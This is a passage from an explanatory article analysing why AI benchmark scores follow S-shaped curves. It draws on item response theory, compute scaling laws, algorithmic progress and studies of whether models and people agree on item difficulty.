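The sorting method could create part of this pattern because it puts questions on which small models guessed well in the easy groups and questions on which they guessed badly in the hard groups. If somewhat larger models make the same guesses with more confidence, the groups' scores will move apart, then come back together as models learn the answers. For example, one question in the easiest group is about roughly what share of Americans favored the Social Security Act in 1935. This fact is obscure, so the small models may have favored the right answer, 90%, by guessing. Sorting the questions by human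 ratings of difficulty would show how much of the pattern remains.

The pattern helped with prediction. Using only models below the take-off point, Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard groups and averaged them. The averaged curve predicted the rise on MMLU, while an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' accuracy did not. They caution that other benchmarks may not show such a clear pattern.

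This account also requires questions to vary in difficulty, since easy and hard questions have to behave differently. It conflicts with the simple version in which success on every question only rises with capability. It also explains only the flat start of the S, because the score levels off at the top for other reasons.

### Capability and effort over time

When the horizontal axis is time, the S could come from the way capability grows. If a benchmark's item difficulties are evenly spread, its score rises in a straight line with capability. If capability grew slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, that score would follow an S over time, even without a bulge in the difficulty distribution.

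A slowdown in capability can't explain why MMLU scores leveled off. The same models are tested on different benchmarks, so a slowdown should bend their score curves at about the same dates. But in 2024, MMLU scores were leveling off while GPQA Diamond scores climbed steeply and FrontierMath scores stayed near zero. Pimpale and colleagues also found that the capability of the best models rose almost linearly with release date.

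Changes in developers' effort are harder to rule out as a cause, because effort can rise and fall separately for each benchmark. Developers may ignore a new test until others report scores on it, then collect training material similar to the test, and lose interest once scores approach the ceiling. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei calls benchmarks an "optimization function" for researchers.

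The retraining experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that such effort can raise scores. When MMLU examples made up 5% of the training text, most of the 80 retrained models scored near 0%. When they made up more than 20%, all of the models scored around 25% or higher, although the models were no larger. Adding examples had much the same effect as using a bigger model. But the experiment doesn't show how much developers have trained their models for any benchmark, or when.

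Developers' effort and a spread of item difficulty can both contribute to an S-shaped curve. Practice may raise models' capability on one benchmark while they still solve the easier items first. The developers' effort would then determine when scores rise, and the spread of difficulty would partly determine the curve's shape. To test for the effect of effort, evaluators could write new items of the same kind, match them to the old ones for human difficulty and keep them private. If models do much better on the old items than on the new ones, developers' effort explains part of the rise.

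## Models that make accuracy a sigmoid function of log compute

Many forecasts of benchmark scores start from log compute because developers know a model's compute before they train it. Predicting a score from log compute by way of individual items requires modeling how capability grows with compute and how success on each item depends on capability. Truong and colleagues combine these two relationships in a method they call item response scaling laws.

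### From compute to a score

For models trained with the same recipe, the method makes capability a straight line in log compute,

θ = c + k · log₁₀ C,

where C is training compute, k is the capability gained from each tenfold increase, and c sets the level of the line. Putting this into the two-parameter item curve gives

P = σ(a(c + k · log₁₀ C − b)).

Each item's chance of success is now a logistic function of log compute, reaching 50% where log₁₀ C = (b − c)/k. The benchmark score is the average of these curves. It follows the cumulative distribution of item difficulty, smoothed because each item's chance of success rises gradually. The curve has the same shape as when the score is plotted against capability, but all horizontal distances are divided by k.

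In an invented example, three items each have a discrimination of 1, and their difficulties are −2, 0 and 3. A model trained with 10¹⁸ operations has a capability of −2, and each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by 2.

| Compute | Capability θ | Easy item (b = −2) | Medium item (b = 0) | Hard item (b = 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | −2 | 50% | 12% | 1% | 21% |
| 10¹⁹ | 0 | 88% | 50% | 5% | 48% |
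| 10²⁰ | 2 | 98% | 88% | 27% | 71% |

The first tenfold increase in compute raises the chance of success by 38 percentage points on the easy item and 4 on the hard one, and the second raises it by 10 and 22. Each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 7.4 on every item. The gains in percentage points differ only because the items start from different places on the same curve.

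Truong and colleagues found a straight-line relationship between capability and log compute on all ten of their benchmarks. This result depends on their assumption that each item's curve is logistic, because they used that curve to estimate capability, θ, and a different curve could bend the line. Their estimates also assume that, at a given capability, success on one item is independent of success on another. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, this assumption can fail when several items share a reading passage.

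They fitted the line only to models that had finished training. Developers usually shrink each training update toward the end of a run, so a copy saved midway tends to be worse than a model that completed its run on the same compute.

### The older route through loss

The standard alternative ignores individual items. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predict a model's loss on the text of the right answers and then convert that loss into accuracy. For MMLU, their fitted formula for the first step is

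L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second step is a single logistic curve for the whole benchmark,

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 · σ(4.83(L − 0.62)).

A loss of 1.0 corresponds to an accuracy of 36%, a loss of 0.8 to 48% and a loss of 0.6 to 65%.

They fitted these formulas to 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of a 7-billion and a 13-billion-parameter model. The small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large ones. The predictions were off by less than a point on MMLU and by about four points on average across eight benchmarks. The largest errors, 10 and 11 points, were on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

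The upper bend of the S has a different cause in each method. In the item-based formula, capability keeps rising with compute, but the score levels off because few unsolved items remain. In the two-step formula, the loss levels off. On MMLU it can't fall below 0.45, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of about 77%, so more compute can't raise the predicted score above that. The best models have since passed 90% with other training methods and another answer format, so 77% is at most a limit for the original training methods and format. The figure is also a long extrapolation from small models.

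A good fit to one curve per benchmark is no evidence for or against a spread of item difficulty. But one of Bhagia and colleagues' side results counts against difficulty as the only cause of a rise. In their main tests, a model's answer was the option to whose text the model assigned the highest probability. When the models had to give the letter of an option instead, they scored at chance early in training and then improved rapidly on every benchmark at about the same time, around step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the larger one. Learning the answer format, the shared obstacle described earlier, would explain such a jump, whereas a spread of difficulty would have staggered the improvement. No single sigmoid could fit the whole curve, so Bhagia and colleagues fitted only the steady rise after the jump.

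### Item curves from 6,612 checkpoints

Truong and colleagues used DataDecide, a collection of small language models that other researchers had trained to compare sources of training text. It covers 25 data mixtures and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It has 6,612 checkpoints, including copies saved during training. Each had answered 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks, giving about 249 million results.

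They estimated the item difficulties and discriminations from five randomly chosen mixtures. For the other 20, they estimated each checkpoint's capability from only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each question to be as informative as possible given the answers so far.

In their preferred version, the result for each question is the probability that the model gave to the text of the right option, adjusted for the option's length. Small models answer many questions wrongly, but this probability can rise well before the answer becomes right. Ordinary IRT treats each result as either right or wrong, and the item's curve gives the chance that it is right. Their variant, Beta-IRT, treats each result as a number between 0 and 1 that varies around the curve's value.

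The extra information makes item difficulties much easier to estimate. In a simulation with 100 one-parameter items, two simulated models were enough to recover the difficulties almost perfectly, while results marked only right or wrong required at least 64. Difficulties are harder to estimate from real data, because the simulated probabilities were generated by the same model that was fitted to them, with little noise added.

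But the substitution redefines an item's difficulty as the capability at which the right option's adjusted probability is 50%, which may differ from the capability at which the model starts to answer correctly. The graded answer can flip abruptly even when this probability rises smoothly, so these data can show that the adjusted probability rises gradually on each item, but not that the chance of a right answer does.

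The fitted curves reproduced the recorded probabilities well for the 20 mixtures not used in calibration. In the main test, Truong and colleagues fitted each method to the smaller models, extrapolated to 1 billion parameters, and counted how often the method correctly predicted which of two data mixtures would lead to higher accuracy.

- On ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU, Beta-IRT did about as well as the two-step method applied to answer probabilities, and both did better than methods using right-or-wrong results.
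- On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, Beta-IRT did best.
- On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no useful trend.

This is good evidence that the method saves evaluation effort, but weaker evidence about the shape of score curves, because a method can rank data mixtures correctly even if it assumes the wrong curve.

### Predicting hard items from easy ones

Truong and colleagues ran another set of tests directly relevant to the difficulty account. They split each benchmark into easy and hard questions by the average probability that models gave the right option. They estimated a checkpoint's capability from the easy questions alone, then combined that estimate with the difficulties and discriminations of the hard questions to predict the score curve on the hard set, without using that checkpoint's answers to any hard question.

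The invented items above illustrate such a prediction. Success on the easy item rises from 50% to 88% to 98%, which implies capabilities of −2, 0 and 2. Those capabilities imply success rates of 1%, 5% and 27% on the hard item. The easy item's curve flattens just as the hard item's starts to climb, so extending the easy item's curve would give the wrong predictions for the hard item.

On OpenBookQA, the predicted curve for the hard questions closely followed the real one. Capability estimated from ARC Easy also predicted the curve on ARC Challenge, a harder set of questions on the same subject. Truong and colleagues concluded from the errors across all ten benchmarks that capability carries over from easy items to hard ones. If the hard questions had depended on a separate skill that improved at a different rate, these predictions should have failed.

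The capabilities estimated from ARC Easy and ARC Challenge have a correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the largest models have 250 times as many parameters as the smallest, and any two tests on which larger models do better will be highly correlated over such a range. Comparing models of the same size would be a stricter test. It would also be useful to check whether a simple curve relating the two scores, fitted to the five calibration mixtures, predicts the hard set as well as the item curves do. If it did, the tests would still support a single capability scale, but not the particular form of the item curves.

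A smaller experiment avoids some of these problems. Truong and colleagues took 12 models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters and sampled up to 2,500 answers to each of 120 questions, so the probabilities are measured success rates. Capability estimated on AIME 2024 predicted how the share of problems solved on AIME 2025 would rise with the number of attempts. The capability estimates from the two exams had a correlation of 0.80, but this figure is imprecise because there were only 12 models. The experiment also left out questions that the models almost never solved, where a prediction from easy to hard questions is most likely to fail.

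### BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description, and in WinoGrande it chooses which of two words fits a gap. Truong and colleagues attribute the failures on these benchmarks to items that are too similar, so that each one provides little information about a model's capability. The standard deviation of item difficulty is 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. For item discrimination, the standard deviations are 0.14, 0.30 and 0.61, respectively.

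Similar difficulties can't be the whole reason. In the two-parameter model, an item provides a²P(1 − P) units of information at capability θ, where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability of a correct answer. A hundred items with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties equal to the model's capability provide 25 units. If their difficulties are spread around that capability with a standard deviation of 2, the total falls to about 15, so items with similar difficulties are more informative about models near that difficulty. Halving every discrimination, by contrast, cuts the total from 25 to about 6.

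Truong and colleagues found that information was low across the whole capability scale on BoolQ and HellaSwag. This suggests that the items have low discriminations, so the probability of a correct answer barely changes as models improve. The figures above describe the spread of the discriminations, not their level. The level also affects steepness, because a narrow spread of difficulty makes a score curve steep only if the probability of answering each item correctly rises sharply with capability.

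Truong and colleagues also describe BoolQ and HellaSwag as extremely noisy. Bhagia and colleagues found the same for BoolQ, and left it and WinoGrande out of their main tests because loss and accuracy fluctuated too much. But HellaSwag had the steadiest loss of the ten benchmarks they checked, and they predicted its accuracy for the two large models to within about two points. They followed one recipe over a large increase in scale, using all 10,042 questions, while Truong and colleagues tried to rank 20 data mixtures from 50 questions each. HellaSwag scores may show the effect of scale clearly but still be poor for telling similar recipes apart.

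### From small models to frontier systems

The item-based results on compute stop at 1 billion parameters, and the method can't simply be used to extrapolate to larger models, because it needs item difficulties estimated from models that have already attempted the items. Models with 1 billion parameters or fewer would be close to guessing on GPQA Diamond, as even Llama 2-70B was, so their answers would give little information about which questions are harder. Truong and colleagues add that difficulties estimated under one test set-up may not hold under another.

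Bhagia and colleagues also used the two-step method, with the same small models, to predict the benchmark accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model. That model was trained with 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 200 times the compute of all the small models together. The errors were larger than for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the benchmarks that had been easiest to predict generally remained so.

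Data from larger models give some support for the straight line. Ho and colleagues estimated capability from scores on many benchmarks and compared it with log compute in three generations of Meta's Llama models. They expected a straight line within each generation and used its slope to measure the effect of compute. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units of capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the same scale, so at that rate, closing the gap with compute alone would take about 500 times as much. However, each generation had only four models, and the slopes ranged from 0.28 to 0.46.

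Frontier models also go through much more training after the stage that these formulas describe. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the article after OpenAI published its own loss figures, as a response. A Chinese news report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the numbers for several OpenAI models. Capability here is measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

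| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A single curve from pretraining loss to accuracy would predict the same score for GPT-4o and o1, and a higher score for GPT-4.5 than for o3. The item-based method doesn't convert pretraining loss to accuracy, but its straight line has the same weakness if models with similar compute differ in how much they gain from reinforcement learning.

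### Log compute when algorithms improve

Even before reinforcement learning, models trained with the same compute can differ in capability, because a developer can spend that compute on a large model and little data or on a small model and a lot of data. By the MMLU formulas above, a model with 37 billion parameters and 740 billion training tokens would score one or two points higher than the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, although both take about the same compute.

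Better data and algorithms make a much larger difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes and public data sets from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Ho and colleagues put the combined effect of algorithms and data on larger models at about a factor of six per year, with estimates ranging from 1 to 50. At a factor of six per year, two models with the same compute, released two years apart, would differ by 0.6 units of capability, more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

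Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability, making total training compute a much worse indicator of capability than pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, but growth in the capability index did not speed up as much.

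Log compute can order models that share a recipe, but not models from different years or developers. The formula can account for this with a separate c and k for each recipe, as Truong and colleagues do for each data mixture. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a leftward shift of the curve relating compute to capability. If a new recipe needs a sixth of the compute at every scale, c rises and k stays the same. Every item's midpoint then moves left by 0.78 on the log₁₀ axis, so the score curve moves left by the same amount and keeps its shape.

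Some innovations make the curve steeper as well as shifting it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls these innovations scale-dependent, because they bring small benefits at low compute and larger ones at high compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An older design needed 6 times as much compute to match a Transformer using about 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times as much to match one using 10¹⁷. A hundredfold increase in compute for the Transformer was therefore equivalent to a 470-fold increase for the older design. If capability is linear in log compute for the older design, k is on average about a third higher for the Transformer over this range, and its score curve would be correspondingly steeper on the same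 items.

Plotting each year's best model against compute mixes the curves for different recipes. In Ho and colleagues' data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units per year, with about 0.30 coming from algorithmic progress and the remaining 0.25 from compute. Capability therefore rose roughly twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as it would have with a single recipe. An S-curve fitted to those models would be about twice as steep as the curve for any one recipe, even though the spread of item difficulty is the same.

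## Whether AI models agree on which items are hard

An item can have a single flipping point only if a benchmark's items have roughly the same order of difficulty for different models. Without such an order, a benchmark's score could still follow an S-curve, but the spread of item difficulty would not explain the curve. Researchers have checked for a common order by comparing pairs of models, mapping the results of more than a thousand models at once, and comparing models with people.

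### Guttman ordering

Suppose a benchmark has one easy, one medium and one hard item, and models go from failing each item to solving it as they improve. A model's results could follow eight patterns, but only four are possible if every model becomes able to solve the items in that same order.

| Score | Possible with a common order | Impossible with a common order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | solves none | |
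| 1 of 3 | solves easy | solves only medium; solves only hard |
| 2 of 3 | solves easy and medium | solves easy and hard; solves medium and hard |
| 3 of 3 | solves all | |

Psychometricians call this a Guttman ordering, after the sociologist Louis Guttman, who used it in the 1940s to analyze attitude surveys. Under this ordering, a model's score determines exactly which items it solved. The 198 items of GPQA Diamond would allow only 199 patterns of right and wrong answers, one for each possible score.

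If half of all models instead solve the three items in the opposite order, every model still solves its first item at the lowest of three capability levels, its second at the middle level and its third at the highest, so the score curve is unchanged. But half of the models now start solving the "easy" item at the lowest level and the other half at the highest. The "hard" item has the same response curve, and all models start solving the medium item at the middle level. Averaged over models, the three items are equally difficult.

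Disagreement therefore moves variance from the difficulty spread s to the item width w and leaves the total, s² + w², unchanged. If the order of items from easiest to hardest were random for each model, the success rate on every item would equal the overall score, as it does for the "compatible" images of Kaplun and colleagues. Removing the items that were hardest for one model would then not make the benchmark easier for the next.

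### Correlations between single results

A simple way to measure agreement is to run two models once on the same items and correlate their right and wrong answers. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) did this as a side check in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, a study of misleading hints. They gave 5,000 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. A thousand were in English, from MMLU-Pro, and the rest were in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, from the related benchmark IndicMMLU-Pro. The models had to reply with a letter, without writing out their reasoning.

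Without hints, the rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, where 1 would mean identical results and 0 no relationship. Differences between the two benchmarks explain almost none of this correlation. The models averaged 62% on the English questions and 48% on the others, and that gap alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.01.

The correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 understate how much models agree on difficulty, partly because chance affects single right-or-wrong results. Two runs of GPT-5 on the second level of GAIA had a correlation of only 0.74, even though each item was equally hard for both runs.

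Differences in overall score also limit how high the correlation can be. Gemma answered 59.4% of the questions correctly and Qwen 43.2%. Even if Gemma had solved every question that Qwen solved, as a Guttman ordering requires, the correlation between their results would have been only 0.72.

Finally, a right-or-wrong result records which side of a threshold the model was on but not how far away. The earlier midpoint formula, (2/π) · arcsin(ρ), can correct for this if ρ is now the correlation between two models' thresholds. Results correlated at 0.40 to 0.52 imply thresholds correlated at about 0.59 to 0.73.

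By the earlier formulas, the difficulty spread would then be 1.2 to 1.6 times the item width, and the climb would be 15% to 23% shorter if each item flipped at the same point for every model. Wang's pooled comparison of similar models gave 16%. Both estimates, which come from different models and benchmarks, imply that a common order of difficulty accounts for most of the score curve's width.

The rest may be lasting disagreement between models or chance. Ravikiran and Vohra ran each model once at a temperature of 0, so repeating the runs would change little, even on questions where the model was close to choosing another option. Sampling many answers at a higher temperature, or recording the probability of each option, would help distinguish lasting disagreement from chance.

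### Agreement for reasons other than difficulty

Averaging over many similar items reduces the effect of chance. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated 200 artificial grammars, each a list of rules for building strings of symbols. They asked eight models whether a grammar's rules could produce given strings, testing some models on up to 1,000 strings per grammar and others on up to 200.

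Larger grammars and longer strings were harder for every model. To test whether the models agreed beyond this, the researchers grouped grammars of similar size and strings of similar length, then computed rank correlations between models within each group. Most of the models tended to agree on which grammars and strings were hard. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini agreed with each other but much less with the rest.

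The two exceptions tended to answer yes, especially to long strings, while most of the others leaned toward no. This bias toward no also casts doubt on the agreement among the others, because two models that always answer no will be right on exactly the same strings, however hard the strings are. Several of the eight models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and agreement was somewhat stronger on the larger grammars and longer strings, where models guess more. Comparing models separately on strings whose correct answer is yes and strings whose correct answer is no would remove most of this effect.

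Models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| Source of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

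Choosing the same wrong option is a different kind of agreement from sharing an order of difficulty. Two models could fail the same items but choose different wrong options, or fail mostly different items but choose the same option on the few they both fail. A high rate of shared mistakes mainly suggests that some wrong options attract most models.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Faulty answer keys may contribute to this, because when the key is wrong, every model that picks the right answer is marked wrong for choosing the same option. About 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty, so they could account for up to half of the recorded mistakes of a model that scores 87%.

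Errors in numerical forecasts can look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two models that answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even though their forecasts would not distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

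### Equal scores from different items

Departures from a common order of difficulty are clearest between models with nearly equal scores. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. Two models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven right answers overall, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug did better on logic puzzles about three objects.

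Another pair, a small Phi-3 model and a much larger DeepSeek model, differed by 14 right answers. The table counts the items by which of the two models solved them.

| | DeepSeek right | DeepSeek wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Phi right | 2,167 | 1,086 |
| Phi wrong | 1,072 | 1,436 |

On 2,158 items, one model was right and the other was wrong. There would have been 14 such items under a Guttman ordering, and about 2,830 if the two models' results had been unrelated. The correlation between their results is 0.24, well below the correlations on MMLU-Pro. But Luo and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate a contrast, so it is probably not typical.

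To study such differences across all the models, they extended the one-parameter model. In its standard form, the log-odds of success are θ − b, so all models share one order of items. The extended version places every model and item on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

log-odds of success = θ − b − distance.

An AI model then does better on items near it than on equally difficult items farther away. The two-parameter model, which gives each item its own discrimination, does not allow this kind of difference, because a more capable AI model still has a better chance on every item.

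The map showed that much of the disagreement had little to do with skill. Items often clustered by their correct answer. In a task called Web of Lies, which asks whether a person in a story is telling the truth, one model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, while another did the reverse. Their scores were almost the same, yet they disagreed on every item, presumably because each gave the same answer every time.

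Some apparent differences in item difficulty also come from how evaluators score answers. A separate test of 18 models on 2,399 items from four benchmarks used the same prompt with two scoring methods. Items clustered more by correct answer when the evaluators compared the probabilities of the option letters than when they compared the probabilities of the full option texts.

Answer preferences don't explain all the differences. Phi did better than DeepSeek on adjective order (92% correct versus 56%) but worse on geometric shapes (22% versus 56%). Luo and colleagues also tested whether the map could help predict results withheld from the fit, using a baseline that already gave each language model its own strength on every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map to this baseline improved the predictions in all ten trials, but only slightly, raising the average probability given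 to the actual result from about 70% to 72%.

This is good evidence that some differences between models remain within tasks, even after allowing for answer preferences. It doesn't measure how much a single capability number misses, because the comparison model was already far more flexible than a one-parameter model.

### One capability or several

Studies of whole benchmarks often find that a single factor explains most of the variation in models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The figure was 79% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which looked at frontier models.

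These results are compatible with much disagreement about single items, because averaging hides it. If the results on any two items had a correlation of only 0.1 across models, the average scores on two separate sets of 100 such items would still have a correlation of 0.92. We can therefore infer little from one strong factor at the level of benchmarks about whether two models with the same score solve the same items.

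Even across whole benchmarks, a single ability score doesn't always capture how models differ. Ho and colleagues mention an analysis of nearly the same data as theirs that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. A single score captures less of the variation on safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. One of the three was how readily a model refuses requests. Models that refused more readily did better on tests with harmful requests and worse on a test with harmless requests that look harmful, so no single order from easy to hard fits those items for all models.

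Even when a benchmark tests several skills, one developer's models may start solving its items in a consistent order. If the models' coding and mathematics improve together with each new release, the order will be consistent for that developer. Another developer's models may start solving the same items in a different order. On a score curve that combines the two, items will then go from failed to solved more gradually than on either developer's own curve.

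### Real difficulty or shared training

Models might agree because some items, perhaps those that need more steps or a rarer fact, are harder for any solver. Or they might agree because developers train similar networks on overlapping text with similar methods, which leaves the models with the same gaps. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one dimension may be enough for language models because they all start by learning to predict internet text.

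Either kind of agreement is enough to explain the score curve of existing models. But if the order of difficulty comes from shared training, a new data source or training method could change it, and item difficulties estimated from old models would then give poor forecasts for new ones.

Kim and colleagues' results show that having the same developer is not the main reason models make the same mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, an average pair of models with different developers and architectures chose the same wrong option about 40% of the time, three times the chance rate. Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Overlapping training text could explain much of this baseline agreement, but the analysis did not measure that overlap. Some models may also have undisclosed connections. One Google model and one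 from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Petty and colleagues tested eight models on randomly generated grammars, which no model could have learned in advance. All eight did worse as the grammars and strings grew, which is weak evidence that the difficulty comes from the task itself. Comparing models with people is a stronger test, because people learned in a very different way.

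### Items that are hard for people

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, compared people and models on 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle has three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession together point to *advocaat*. Nine native speakers took part, so that three people attempted each puzzle, and every model saw each puzzle with its clues in all six possible orders. The table shows how often four of the models solved the puzzles, grouped by how many of the three people had succeeded.

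| Model | None of 3 (43 puzzles) | 1 of 3 (47) | 2 of 3 (53) | All 3 (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

The puzzles that all three people missed were also the hardest group for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it solved 72.5% of them. Its odds of success were nearly eight times as high on the puzzles that all three people solved. For GPT-4.1, the ratio was about eight. In the one-parameter model, the ratio of the odds on two items is the same for every test-taker, so these results fit a common order of difficulty, with GPT-5.6 Sol simply having higher ability.

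Three attempts are a rough measure of human difficulty. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, all three will miss it about a third of the time, so some of the 43 puzzles were probably not very hard for people. People and models may also agree partly because they have similar experience, and not only because of the puzzles themselves. Answers that appear often in Dutch newspapers were easier for both, and both have seen those words more often than rare ones.

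Evidence from a much larger set of human results is more mixed. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players form words from seven letters and must use one particular letter in each. For every word, they knew how many of 10,000 players had found it, though some players may have used hints. They ran seven models in 39 set-ups and recorded which words each missed. Across the models, the rank correlations between human and model difficulty ranged from 0.28 to 0.42.

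Some words were easy for people and hard for nearly every model. On average, 91% of players found "data", but the models missed it in 94% of the runs. "Papa", "illicit" and "acai" were similar. Nine of the 39 set-ups used Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5-mini, and the rest used Qwen models, so even the Claude and GPT runs must have missed "data" most of the time. The word was surely in the models' vocabulary. Tuck and Verma suggest that the models favor typical letter patterns and overlook unusual ones, but did not test this.

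Neither explanation for the agreement is enough on its own. Models and people partly agree on which items are harder in both kinds of puzzle, which is hard to explain by training methods that only models share. But models from three developers also share weaknesses that people don't have. If a new training method removed those weaknesses, words such as "data" could go from being among the hardest items for models to being among the easiest.

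### Rating difficulty and experiencing it

A model's difficulty rating for an item may not match its own performance on that item. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both for 21 models, using more than 4,000 questions from medical licensing, English reading and SAT exams. Each exam came with difficulty data based on real students' results. The models first rated the difficulty of each question with the correct answer provided. Separately, they took the exams without the answers, and the researchers used the one-parameter model to estimate how difficult the questions were for the models.

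| Exam | Ratings vs. student difficulty (average of models) | Models' own results vs. student difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| English reading | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results. This is evidence that the models rate difficulty similarly, but not that they solve items in the same order, which can be tested only with the models' own results.

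In the table, the models' own results match student difficulty as well as their ratings do on average, with a mean correlation of 0.28 for both. Li and colleagues conclude that the results match even less well than the ratings, which is true of the best raters, such as GPT-4.1, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with student difficulty.

The correlations for the models' own results may be low partly because the exams were too easy. At least 90% of the models solved about three quarters of the medical questions, including 70% of those in the hardest third for students. Such questions have nearly the same estimated difficulty for models, so they can hardly be ranked for comparison with the students' results. Outright reversals were rare. On each exam, at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest were missed by more than half of the models. Harder exams or weaker models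 would allow a better test.

Difficulty ratings were also poor predictors of a model's own mistakes. When one question that a model got wrong was paired with one that it got right, the first had the higher rating only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random ratings. GPT-5 did best, with 67%.

People's difficulty ratings can mislead too. Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) had three annotators label each of the 150 questions in *AraLingBench*, a test of Arabic grammar, spelling and reading, as easy, medium or hard. The median accuracy of 35 models was 58% on the easy questions, 50% on the medium ones and 54% on the hard ones. The rise from medium to hard means little, because with only 26 hard questions, each was worth almost four points. Still, the labels were only weakly related to the models' accuracy.

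## What makes some benchmark curves steeper than others

The best models took about 2.4 years to climb from 10% to 90% of the range above guessing on GPQA Diamond, but about one year on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics contest. The OTIS problems may be more alike in difficulty, or models may have been improving faster while they were learning to solve them. Separating these explanations requires a single capability scale for many benchmarks, such as the one Epoch AI has built.

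### Epoch AI's model and its slopes

Ho and colleagues describe every benchmark with the same formula,

score = σ(α(C − D)),

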